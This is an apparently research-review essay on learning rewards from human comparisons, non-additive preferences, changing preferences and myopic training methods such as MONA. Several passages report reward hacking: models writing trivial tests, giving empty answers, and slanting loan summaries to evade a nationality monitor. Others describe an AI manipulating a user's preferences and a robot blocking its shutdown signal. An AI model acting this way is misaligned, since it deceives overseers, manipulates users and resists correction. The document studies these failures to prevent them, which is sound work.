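This means r(5) = r(1). But the judge prefers (5, 5) to (1, 1), which requires r(5) to be greater than r(1). No assignment of rewards to scores can satisfy both conditions.

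The network will fit a compromise between the two comparisons. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of each, and the judge chooses (5, 1) over (1, 1) half the time and (5, 5) over (1, 1) every time. The best fit then makes r(5) about 1.01 higher than r(1), so the network predicts that the judge will make the first choice 73 per cent of the time and the second 88 per cent of the time. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't reduce these errors.

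The mistake gets worse over longer periods. Suppose steps can also score 3, with a reward somewhere between the other two. The judge prefers a run of all 3s to a run of 5s with a single 1, but under any sum, enough 5s will make up for the 1. So even if the judge cares only about avoiding danger, an agent could learn from the judge's comparisons that one dangerous moment is worth accepting for a long, smooth drive. Real raters are less extreme, but the peak-end findings suggest that they too may give the worst moment extra weight.

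A reward that depends on earlier steps can fit this judge's choices. If a 5 that follows another 5 earns 1 and every other step earns 0, the sums put the clips in the right order. Christiano and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the reward could depend on the whole sequence of observations, with a recurrent neural network carrying information from step to step. Their reward for Atari games used the last four observations. Early and colleagues (2022) later used labels for whole trajectories to learn rewards that depend on the past. The Preference Transformer (2023) learned such rewards from comparisons, along with a weight for how much each step matters.

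Learning from comparisons therefore makes sense for any utility over histories. But if preferences aren't additive, short clips are much less informative. A person's judgment of a two-second clip of a near miss can't show how they would feel about it if it were the third that day.

### What does a comparison express?

Even people whose preferences add up may not judge a clip by the rewards it contains. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is about to crash but hasn't yet. In the second, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape is the only event with a negative reward, so the first clip has the higher summed reward, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

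Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by *regret*, which measures how far each action falls short of the best one available:

regret = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)]

V*(s) is the best expected return from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the best expected return after taking action a there. Only actions worse than the best one add to regret. The logistic formula stays the same, except that the clip with less regret is now the more likely choice. When Knox and colleagues asked people to compare routes in a delivery game, regret predicted their choices better than summed reward did and led to policies that better matched what people wanted.

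They also prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Comparisons based on summed reward aren't always enough. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, so it should finish quickly. Adding 2 to the reward for every step makes it 1, so the agent should never finish. But this raises the sums of two equally long clips by the same amount, so people's choices between them don't change, and the learner can't tell whether the agent should finish quickly or never finish.

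Summed reward also causes trouble if people never make mistakes. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one either wins a prize or loses 10, with equal chances. People will rank the three outcomes in the same order whether the prize is worth 9 or 11, but the risk is worth taking only if the prize is worth 11. When people do make mistakes, the logistic formula can estimate how much two outcomes differ in value from how often people pick the worse one.

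Regret also has a weakness, because it assumes that people know which actions are best. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a person who wants a robot on a grid to reach treasure quickly. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left side of the grid will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, and so prefers clips in which it heads left. A learner that uses regret and assumes the person understands the grid will infer that the person values moving left for its own sake.

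Marklund and Van Roy's alternative is the *bootstrapped return*:

Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T)

V(s_T) is how much reward the person expects after the clip's last state, whether or not they are right. The learner estimates both r and V but gives the agent only r. A person comparing clips of chess games may prefer one in which their side captures the queen. V can account for this preference, leaving r to reward only winning. Christiano and colleagues' results offer some support for this idea, since their raters tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars in a racing game.

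Marklund and Van Roy prove that if r and V together explain a person's choices between clips, r alone correctly ranks lotteries over infinite futures. The theorem assumes that people compare clips by comparing the futures they imagine following them, and that a clip has no permanent effect on how the imagined world behaves. It also assumes that a sum of rewards can represent the person's preferences over infinite futures.

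The method was tested on two simulated people who shared a goal but disagreed about whether a five-by-five grid wrapped around. It recovered nearly the same rewards from both, but needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to do so accurately. It learned faster when both clips ended in the same state, because V then cancels out.

The table shows which combinations are guaranteed to recover the right goal from unlimited comparisons, when the learner knows how the environment works.

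| How people choose | Learner assumes summed reward | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret | Only if people's beliefs are correct | Only if people's beliefs are correct | Only if people's beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

A learner can wrongly assume summed reward and still succeed when people choose by regret. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) explains that the learned reward then measures how good each action is compared with the best one, and maximising that leads to the best policy. Researchers are still looking for better models. *SP3O* (2026) proposes one between summed reward and regret, and *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to language models.

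All three models in the table still assume a sum. Regret is a sum of shortfalls, one for each step, and the bootstrapped return adds one more term, V, which depends only on the last state. The worst-moment judge is indifferent between (5, 1) and (1, 1) but prefers (5, 5) to (1, 5). The clips in each pair differ only in their first step and end in the same way, so V cancels out. Changing the first step from 1 to 5 would have to add nothing in the first pair and something in the second, but in a sum it adds the same amount to both. Regret leads to the same contradiction unless the state records the lowest score so far. The guarantees in the table don't cover this judge, whichever model the learner uses.

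### One score for a whole response

Most language-model training avoids this problem. A person compares two complete responses to a prompt, and a reward model gives each response a single score. If x is the prompt and y⁺ and y⁻ are the two responses, the chance that the person prefers y⁺ is the logistic function of

r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

The whole response counts as one step, so the model requires no assumption about how sentences or paragraphs combine. It could fit a reader who judges an essay by its worst paragraph. Developers now mostly train models on mathematics and code with automatic checks, which also usually score the complete answer.

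The model assumes that each response has a fixed score. Lambert points out in *The Nature of Preferences* that raters' preferences may shift as they label one example after another, but this is a separate problem from additivity.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, seems to bring the sum back. It trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and DPO scores a response by adding up a number for each token:

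β Σ log [π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) / π_ref(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)]

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the model before training, and β controls how far training can move π from π_ref. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so this sum equals β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], which is a score for the whole response.

To see why the sum doesn't restrict what people can prefer, start with any whole-response score r(x, y). Suppose we want a model that scores as highly as possible, minus β times a penalty for moving away from π_ref. The best such model gives each response a probability proportional to

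π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on x

The last term is the same for any two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels when we compare them. This works no matter how r depends on the response, as long as π_ref gives every response a nonzero probability.

For example, suppose a response has two tokens, each either good or poor. The original model produces all four combinations equally often, and β = 1. A worst-moment judge gives a score of 1.61 (the logarithm of 5) if both tokens are good, and 0 otherwise. The best model then produces two good tokens 5/8 of the time and each of the other combinations 1/8 of the time. Its token scores are:

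| Response | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, good | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Good, poor | 0.41 | −1.10 | −0.69 |
| Poor, good | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Poor, poor | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

A good second token scores 1.61 more than a poor one if the first token was good, and the same if the first was poor. The totals differ by exactly what the judge's scores require, because each token's score can depend on all the tokens before it, just as the rewards in the worst-moment drive depend on the past.

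The same formula can be restrictive outside language models. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares trajectories by multiplying the probability of each action given only the current state. The logarithm of that product is a sum of terms that each depend only on the current state and action, so it can't represent the worst-moment judge unless the state records the past. A language model's state does record the past, because it consists of all the text so far.

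### Combining scores for steps

A single score for a long solution doesn't show where the solution went wrong. Developers can instead use a *process reward model*, which scores each step of the reasoning, but they then need a way to combine the scores. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports that they typically use the sum or the mean. The choice can reverse which solution wins:

| Step scores | Sum | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
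|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.2 |
| 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, then seven more steps of 0.9 | 8.2 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.2 |

The solution in the last row has the same bad step as the solution above it, followed by seven easy steps. Adding easy steps raises the sum most, but it also raises the mean, and only the minimum stays the same.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared summing the scores for each step of a solution with taking the minimum score, by training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. When they used the sum, training collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 the model averaged about 30 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5 before training. The process reward model had given high scores to steps in which the model thought about the problem, so the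 model being trained learned to keep thinking and never solve anything. This is *reward hacking*, in which a system raises its score without doing its task better.

With the minimum, training was stable for more than 200 steps, and the model's average rose to 49.3 per cent. But at step 270 the model started reward hacking, giving empty answers or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you". The process reward model scored these highly because it couldn't detect that the response ended there. The minimum had delayed reward hacking, but it couldn't correct mistakes in the scores. When Cheng and colleagues also rewarded correct final answers on a tenth of the problems, training was stable and the average reached 53.3 per cent.

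Cheng and colleagues implemented the minimum as a sum. They multiply each score rᵢ by a weight:

wᵢ = e^(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(−rⱼ/T)

When T is small, nearly all the weight goes to the lowest score. With the paper's setting of T = 0.1, scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 become about 0.001, 0.199 and 0.002, which add up to 0.202. The rest of the training code can then add up rewards as usual. A step's reward now depends on the scores of all the other steps, including later ones, so the trainer can calculate it only after the solution is finished.

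A newer experiment suggests that the collapse did not happen only because a sum grows with the number of steps. In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared the minimum with the mean on medical exam questions, keeping everything else the same. Accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points with the minimum. With the mean, it ended 0.9 points below where it started, even though the reward was close to its maximum of 1. Their explanation is that the model can hide a weak step among strong ones.

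Both results make sense for reasoning, where one wrong step can ruin the answer. They don't show that the minimum is best for other tasks, such as rating a holiday, which can be good despite one bad afternoon.

The minimum also depends on a single score, so one scoring error can decide the result. *VeriGate* (2026) criticises methods that reduce all the step scores to one number for this reason. It gives each step the sum of its own score and all later scores, which smooths out errors and gives more credit to steps that lead to good reasoning. This may be consistent with Cheng and colleagues' results, since a sum can work well when the scores are hard to exploit.

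Other ways of combining scores fall between the sum and the minimum. *Grounding the Score* (2026) ranks solutions by the geometric mean of their step scores. For solutions of the same length, this is equivalent to ranking by the sum of the scores' logarithms, so it is additive, but it still penalises a very low score heavily. The paper also considers a score that rewards runs of consecutive correct steps, which is path-dependent because the value of a correct step depends on how many came just before it. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces a solution's score when the scores of neighbouring steps vary too much, so the value of one step depends on the steps around it.

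Developers can also avoid combining scores for individual steps. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) judges a software agent's finished run against a list of criteria. It adds up the criteria scores, but each score can depend on the entire run. An agent that fixed a bug after a messy search can therefore score lower than one that worked methodically, without anyone deciding how much each action was worth.

### Conversations and repeated habits

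Scoring replies separately can miss preferences about how they fit together. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write counselling replies, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. The model's score on a separate benchmark of counselling quality peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37, while its reward kept rising. When they trained a model to write short stories, almost all of its stories eventually contained the word "galactic".

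Training adds up the scores of separate replies, so it can't reflect a preference for variety between them, however accurately the reward model scores each one. One reply that begins with "Okay" does no harm, and neither does one story about a galactic empire, but the model produces so many of them that the sameness is a problem.

Baldo and colleagues then trained the model on longer conversations, in which it wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the model's reward was the mean of these scores. A reply's score could therefore depend on earlier replies, so the reward model could have penalised repetition. The benchmark score still rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, so access to the history wasn't enough to make the reward model use it well.

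Baldo and colleagues had more success with a second language model that looks for suspicious habits during training and writes penalties for them. In the original counselling experiment, this raised the final benchmark score from 3.37 to 3.80. The method drops a penalty once the habit no longer appears in a batch of responses, so the set of penalties depends on how common habits are, even though the reward for a single reply does not. In the longer conversations, the method penalises each habit only once, no matter how many replies show it, so once one reply has begun with "Okay", the model can begin the other three the same way without a further penalty.

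Taking the mean is useful when conversations or tasks vary in length. *SeekJudge* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, averages the scores of their actions so that an agent doesn't score higher by taking longer. When runs are the same length, the mean ranks them in the same order as a sum.

People could instead compare entire conversations, which would require no assumption about how the turns combine. But a single verdict on a conversation doesn't show which turn made it better, and *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) notes that the benefit of an early question or suggestion may appear only several turns later. According to *MUSIC* (2025), standard collections of comparisons also mostly contain conversations that differ in their final turn. A reward model trained on them could in principle represent any preference about the whole conversation,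 but it mostly learns to judge the last reply.

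## What if the preferences to be served change over time?

Learning from comparisons assumes that people's preferences stay the same from when a system learns them to when it acts on them. Preferences often change, and the system itself may be the cause. A chatbot or video feed that people use every day can change what they like, and a system rewarded for satisfying people may get more reward by making them easier to satisfy.

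A single utility function over histories, u(h), can describe a person with a habit. But when the preferences themselves change, there are several such functions, and they can assign different utilities to the same history.

### Whose judgement counts?

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) extend the Markov decision process to cover preferences that change over time. They add a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which determines the reward function the person would use to judge any step. The AI's actions can change both θ and the outside world.

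In their main example, an AI decides at each step whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Showing them makes Bob a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob rates a step without conspiracy theories 10 and a step with them −100. Bob the conspiracy theorist rates a step without them −100 and a step with them 100. Suppose he starts out ordinary and the interaction lasts three steps.

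| Preferences that score each step | Total for doing nothing | Total for showing conspiracy theories | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 30 | −300 | Nothing |
| Current | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Manipulates Bob |
| Final | 30 | 300 | Manipulates Bob |

If current preferences count, the AI scores −100 once and then 100 at every later step. If final preferences count, it avoids even the −100, because by the end Bob approves of the first step too.

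Both kinds of scoring resemble methods in use. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time score each step by what the user wants at that moment. Training from human feedback is closer to using final preferences, because raters judge a response after reading it. A model can therefore gain by flattering them or hiding information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that such training may reward models for manipulating users.

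Scoring by initial preferences protects Bob here, but if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the AI would have kept him one. This scoring can also lead an AI to push people away from the preferences it serves. Another of Carroll and colleagues' examples is Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition persuades him to write poetry and keeps him writing even though he comes to hate it.

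They compare five other objectives:

- Scoring by the preferences the person would have had without the AI protects Bob but still pushes Derek into poetry.
- Scoring by current preferences, but forbidding the AI to change how preferences develop, protects both men. It also rules out teaching or therapy that would change what someone wants.
- Looking only one step ahead protects Bob, but such an AI would show clickbait to a reader who will later resent it.
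- Choosing one set of preferences as the correct one works if the designer chooses well.
- A unanimity rule lets the AI act only if every set of preferences the person could come to have rates the result at least as highly as inaction. For Bob, that leaves only inaction.

No rule based only on payoffs can settle every case. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge when she is tired but does when she is energetic, and the payoffs are identical to Bob's. Anyone who thinks the AI should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone must be relying on something the model leaves out.

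### Which conclusions need a sum?

All these objectives add up rewards over time. Carroll and colleagues say that the objectives "implicitly endorse the assumption of additive utility" and that this assumption is contested as a way to assess well-being. They add in a footnote that the assumption does not restrict the designer if the state includes the history, because the designer can then give the whole reward at the end.

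That works once the designer has settled on a single u(h), but it doesn't help to define scoring by current preferences. If each version of Bob gives all his reward at the last step, only his state of mind at that step counts. Defining this objective therefore requires per-period rewards. The unanimity rule and scoring by initial or final preferences need only a utility over histories for each state of mind.

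Most of the paper's negative conclusions also hold without additivity. Bob and Derek are counterexamples with additive preferences, which are a special case of utilities over histories, so an objective that fails for them can't be safe for all such utilities. The comparison with Diana doesn't require a sum either, since any function of the history that uses only the model's numbers treats the two cases alike.

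One theorem does depend on adding up rewards over time. It covers a class of deterministic environments in which the person has two possible sets of preferences and the AI can switch them once, irreversibly. If the switch makes a higher average reward per step possible, an AI that serves current preferences will make it, provided the interaction lasts long enough for the extra reward to outweigh any one-off loss.

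If the AI judged Bob's interaction by its worst step instead of adding up its steps, it would do nothing rather than manipulate him, because manipulation would score −100 however long it lasted and doing nothing would score 10. But this doesn't work in every case. If Bob started as a conspiracy theorist, the first step without conspiracy theories would score −100, so the AI would keep showing them to him.

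Adding up the scores also assumes that Bob's two selves use the same scale. Ordinary Bob could prevent the manipulation by exaggerating his rating of the first step from −100 to −1,000. The conspiracy theorist could then exaggerate too, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this escalation would never reach a stable point. Taking the minimum has the same weakness, since it also compares the two selves' scores.

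### Combining patient and impatient people

Preferences can also seem to change when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose a household robot serves Ana, whose daily discount factor is 0.9, and Tom, whose daily discount factor is 0.5. The robot will have one free hour on Wednesday, which it can spend fixing Ana's bicycle, worth 6 to her, or cooking Tom's dinner, worth 10 to him. It gives both people equal weight and adds up their discounted values.

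| | Bicycle | Dinner | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, equal weights | 6 × 0.9² = 4.86 | 10 × 0.5² = 2.50 | Bicycle |
| Wednesday, equal weights | 6 | 10 | Dinner |
| Wednesday, weights of 0.81 and 0.25 | 4.86 | 2.50 | Bicycle |

On Monday the robot plans to fix the bicycle, and on Wednesday it cooks dinner instead. Ana's and Tom's individual preferences stay consistent, so the reversal comes entirely from combining them.

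Pitis proves that no fixed weights solve this problem in general. When people have different discount factors, no combined ranking that ignores history can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, be dynamically consistent, give everyone some influence, and be indifferent whenever everyone is. Together with the axioms, the last condition makes the combined value a weighted sum of the individual values.

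To see why, take two futures that Ana finds equally good but Tom doesn't. Only Tom's preference separates them, so the robot has to use his discount factor, 0.5. If only Ana prefers one future to the other, the robot has to use hers, 0.9, so no single discount factor works in both cases.

The solution is to let the weights depend on history. Each day, the robot multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor. By Wednesday, Ana's weight is 0.9² = 0.81 and Tom's is 0.5² = 0.25, so the robot compares the same numbers as on Monday and keeps to its plan. The weights here depend only on how many days have passed, but if discount factors vary with events, the weights depend on which events occurred. Either way, the robot only has to store one extra number per person. The solution determines the ratio between the weights but not the robot's own discount factor, which Pitis calls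 a normative question and leaves open.

Consistency has a price, because Monday's plan now governs everything that follows. After ten days, Tom's weight is about 0.3 per cent of Ana's, so the robot almost ignores him, even though he cares about the present as much as ever. Pitis suggests a compromise called *historical discounting*, which mixes some of the original weight back in at each step:

new weight = η × (old weight × γᵢ/γ) + (1 − η) × original weight

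Here γᵢ is the person's discount factor, γ is the robot's, and η sets how much the past counts. If γ and η are both 0.9, Ana's weight stays at 1, while Tom's falls from 1 to 0.6, then 0.4, and settles at 0.2. On Wednesday, dinner is worth 10 × 0.4 = 4, so the robot still fixes the bicycle. If dinner were worth 16 to Tom, the robot would plan to fix the bicycle, by 4.86 to 4, but then cook dinner instead, by 6.4 to 6. The robot accepts some reversals like this so that Tom's preferences continue to influence what it does.

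The same formula can handle tastes that really change. Pitis applies it to the agent that planned to play for one day and then work forever, but now supposes that the agent gradually comes to value occasional play. With η = 0.95, the agent plays once, works for 23 days and then plays every tenth day. By its original preferences, this schedule is only about 1 per cent worse than the original plan.

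### Inferring goals from people who change plans

A system that infers people's preferences from their behaviour has to rely on choices they may later reverse. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later has a reward of 30. A person who discounts hyperbolically, with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, values the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so they join. Once they have joined, they value exercising at −16 + 15 = −1, so they would rather go home.

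Their behaviour depends on how they handle this conflict, which Strotz analysed. A naive person joins and never exercises, a sophisticated one doesn't join, and a resolute one joins and exercises. All three have the same rewards and discounting, so an observer who doesn't know which kind they are watching can easily misread the person's goals.

Knowing the kind of person isn't enough either. Suppose someone gives tomorrow half the weight of today, and usually chooses an outing over a quiet evening worth 4. How often they choose the quiet evening by mistake shows that they value the outing at 5. But that fits at least two explanations:

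| What the outing is like | Value to the person | Value with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Dull tonight (0), rewarding tomorrow (10) | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| Fun tonight (10), a hangover tomorrow (−10) | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 9 = 1 |

An assistant that plans for the person with γ = 0.9 should recommend the outing in the first case and the quiet evening in the second. It can't determine which case it is in by observing the same choice more times.

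Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is widespread. In nearly every environment where episodes always end, every reward function has a counterpart that produces exactly the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting. The exception is when the assistant's γ equals the weight the person gives to the next step. Even then, the problem arises in some environments unless the person discounts exponentially over the whole episode. An assistant would need other evidence, such as what the person says when asked how they felt the next day.

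This ambiguity arises even though the model assumes that preferences add up. The model allows any weight d(t) on the reward at step t, but the value of a history is still Σ d(t)rₜ, with Markov rewards. Someone with a habit falls outside the model, and an observer would also have to infer how strong the habit is. Even an assistant that knew all the rewards would have to decide whether to serve the preferences the person had when they joined the gym or their current wish to go home.

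### Judging the whole course

Some proposals avoid scoring each step. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, suggest that a system that can't satisfy everyone with one decision could serve different people at different times. Their scheme has three parts: a measure of how well each person has fared over the history so far, a rule for when to apply that measure, and a function that combines all the results.

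They illustrate it with an AI that books restaurants for five friends. After every ten dinners, it counts how many each friend has had so far at their favourite kind of restaurant, and the score is the product of all the counts. With two friends and twenty dinners, alternating gives counts of 5 and 5 at the first check and 10 and 10 at the second, for a score of 2,500. If one friend instead gets nine of the first ten dinners and the other gets nine of the next ten, the score is 9 × 1 × 10 × 10 = 900. Adding the counts would give both schedules a score of 30.

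This score isn't a sum over dinners, because the value of another Thai dinner depends on how many there have already been. The scheme doesn't need additive preferences either, because the measure of how each person has fared can be any function of the history. The AI does need a memory, though here a few counts are enough. Because the score is a product, if one friend has had no suitable dinner by the first check, it is zero whatever happens later, and the AI has no reason to make it up to them. The worst-moment preference has a similar drawback.

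Klassen and colleagues leave open which measure, timing and combining function to use, and suggest looking at how people take turns and queue. They also note that a group with less varied tastes may be easier to satisfy, so the AI could have a reason to make the friends more alike.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) includes changes in a person's preferences among the things the system must control. The system should maximise the person's well-being over the whole interaction, subject to limits on how it changes the person. One limit is on conflict between the person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. Another is on how much the person would regret the interaction, judged by their preferences at the end.

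Well-being here is a function of the whole trajectory and need not divide into periods. The limit on inner conflict, however, applies to a discounted sum, Σ γᵗDₜ, where Dₜ measures the conflict at step t, so one severe crisis can count the same as many minor tensions. If γ is 0.9, conflict at step 50 counts about 0.5 per cent as much as conflict at the start, so a system could stay within the limit by postponing conflict. Setting γ to 1, which the formula allows, removes the advantage of delay, but many minor tensions can still count the same as a crisis.

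Kanwal and Tran present this as a sketch. They don't say how to calculate well-being, which the system has to estimate from behaviour and feedback. They list several ways to measure inner conflict without choosing one, and don't say how much conflict or regret to allow. The limit on regret has the same weakness as scoring by final preferences. Bob the conspiracy theorist doesn't regret becoming one, so protecting him depends on the separate limits on manipulation they call for.

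## Can an agent be myopic if its utility does not divide into periods?

An AI that looks only one step ahead won't turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because doing so would increase its reward only later. Likewise, an agent might disable its off-switch or hide a mistake to collect more reward later, but it has no reason to if later rewards don't count. A *myopic* agent in this sense maximises only the current step's reward, which means setting the discount factor γ to 0.

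A myopic agent needs a reward for the current step. If people's preferences rank only complete histories, a designer has to decide how much of a history's utility to assign to each step, and different decisions produce different myopic agents.

### The same totals, a different choice

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, with no discounting (γ = 1). Action A yields 1 now and nothing later, and action B yields nothing now and 3 later. A far-sighted agent chooses B, and a myopic one chooses A.

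The designer can bring B's reward forward. Let Φ be a *potential*, a number assigned to each state, and let the designer add the change in potential to the reward for each step from a state s to a state s′:

r′ = r + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose Φ is 5 in the state that follows B and 0 everywhere else. B's first step enters that state and gains 5, and its second step leaves it and loses 5.

| | Reward now | Reward later | Total |
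|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B, original rewards | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B, with the potential | 5 | −2 | 3 |

The totals are the same as before, so a far-sighted agent still chooses B. The myopic agent now chooses B too, because B's first reward is 5 and A's is 1. If the designer had put the potential of 5 after A instead, A's rewards would be 6 and −5, and the myopic agent would choose A because B's first reward would be 0.

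Adding a potential doesn't change how the totals compare if every history starts in the same state and Φ is 0 at the end. When we add up the rewards, the intermediate terms cancel, as they did for the worst-moment drive, leaving the final potential minus the initial one, which is the same for every history. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved the general result in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, using γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) when rewards are discounted. Designers use this *potential-based shaping* to speed up learning by rewarding progress. Other bonuses can encourage the wrong behavior. For example, an agent that earns a bonus for approaching its goal but loses nothing for moving away can go round in circles to collect the bonus.

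*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) reports that shaping is the only kind of added reward that preserves the best policies however the environment behaves, and that this holds even with certain kinds of knowledge about the environment. But these guarantees are for agents that maximise the whole discounted sum, and as the example shows, they don't hold for an agent that maximises each step's reward alone. With a general utility over histories, the designer has even more freedom, because the potential can depend on everything that has happened so far.

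Bowling and colleagues' theorem determines the reward for each step, apart from its scale, but it assumes that preferences rank unfinished histories as well as finished ones. A designer could supply that ranking by judging how good each history would be if it ended there. In the example, stopping after A is worth 1 and stopping after B is worth 0, so the myopic agent should choose A. But an agent judged this way would never start building a bridge, because a half-built bridge is worth nothing.

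At the other extreme, the designer could set each state's potential to the highest total reward the agent can still expect from that state. The potential is 3 at the start, 3 after B and 0 after A. B's first reward becomes 0 + 3 − 3 = 0 and A's becomes 1 + 0 − 3 = −2, so the myopic agent chooses B, as a far-sighted one would. Setting γ to 0 therefore doesn't limit an agent's foresight if its reward already contains a forecast, and the agent's safety then depends largely on who makes that forecast.

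### Foresight from an overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, get the forecast from an overseer. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the reward for each action has two parts:

r = r_I + r_A

Here r_I is the immediate reward from the task, and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent maximises this reward one step at a time. This is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent sets up a trick at one step and gets the reward for it at a later one. An overseer who sees no use in the set-up won't approve of it, so the agent gains nothing by it. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise the trick.

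Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both methods used the same rewards, but ordinary training also gave earlier steps credit for later rewards.

In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, and it was rewarded when the program passed those tests. After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training had learned to cheat. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

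The second setting was a made-up loan office. The model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to decide whether to lend. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that cash flow gave the right answer 70 per cent of the time and nationality always did. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA reached roughly that level. Ordinary training exceeded it because the model learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not detect this.

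In the third test, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent that first blocked the camera could push in a second box and earn twice the reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced this test and found that agents hacked the reward in 91.5 per cent of cases with ordinary training and in none with MONA when a perfect overseer gave the approval.

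The overseer must judge whether a plan seems good without seeing how it turns out. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval for the loan summaries on the decisions of a second, unchanging model, the hack came back, because the model in training learned to write summaries whose tone led the second model to use nationality without detecting it.

MONA can't prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as a program that looks up the expected answer to each test. The agent also still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action, and it will miss good plans that the overseer doesn't understand, such as AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring was enough.

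A designer can reduce these drawbacks by letting the agent look several steps ahead. In the camera test, this made agents better at the task when the approval was noisy, but looking too far ahead brought back the hack. Even one extra step can make the result much worse. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the most attractive two-step plan leads to a large loss at the third step.

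### Foresight from the agent itself

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, uses the agent's own forecast. The method is meant to make an agent accept *updates*, meaning changes to its goal, including shutdown, that people send through an authorised channel. The designer first gives the agent a free way to refuse updates. The agent then has no reason to spend effort on preventing them in any other way. Next, the designer sets γ to 0 and gives each action the reward

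R = Q(s, a₀) + δ × (1 if the agent accepts updates, 0 if it refuses)

Q(s, a₀) is the discounted return the agent predicts under its original goal if it takes the action and refuses updates. The agent receives this prediction as its reward whether it refuses or accepts, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts.

Suppose a robot is heading for a target and people will probably shut it down on the way. It can go straight there or make a detour to press a button that blocks the shutdown signal. Let δ = 1.

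| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept updates | 2 | 11 |
| Press the button, refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button, accept updates | 9 | 10 |

With the original goal, the robot goes straight and refuses. If the designer forbids refusal, the robot presses the button. After the transformation, it goes straight and accepts. Unlike utility indifference, the transformation doesn't require anyone to calculate compensation for a shutdown. The robot also receives its reward when it chooses an action, before carrying it out, so the action can't tamper with the reward.

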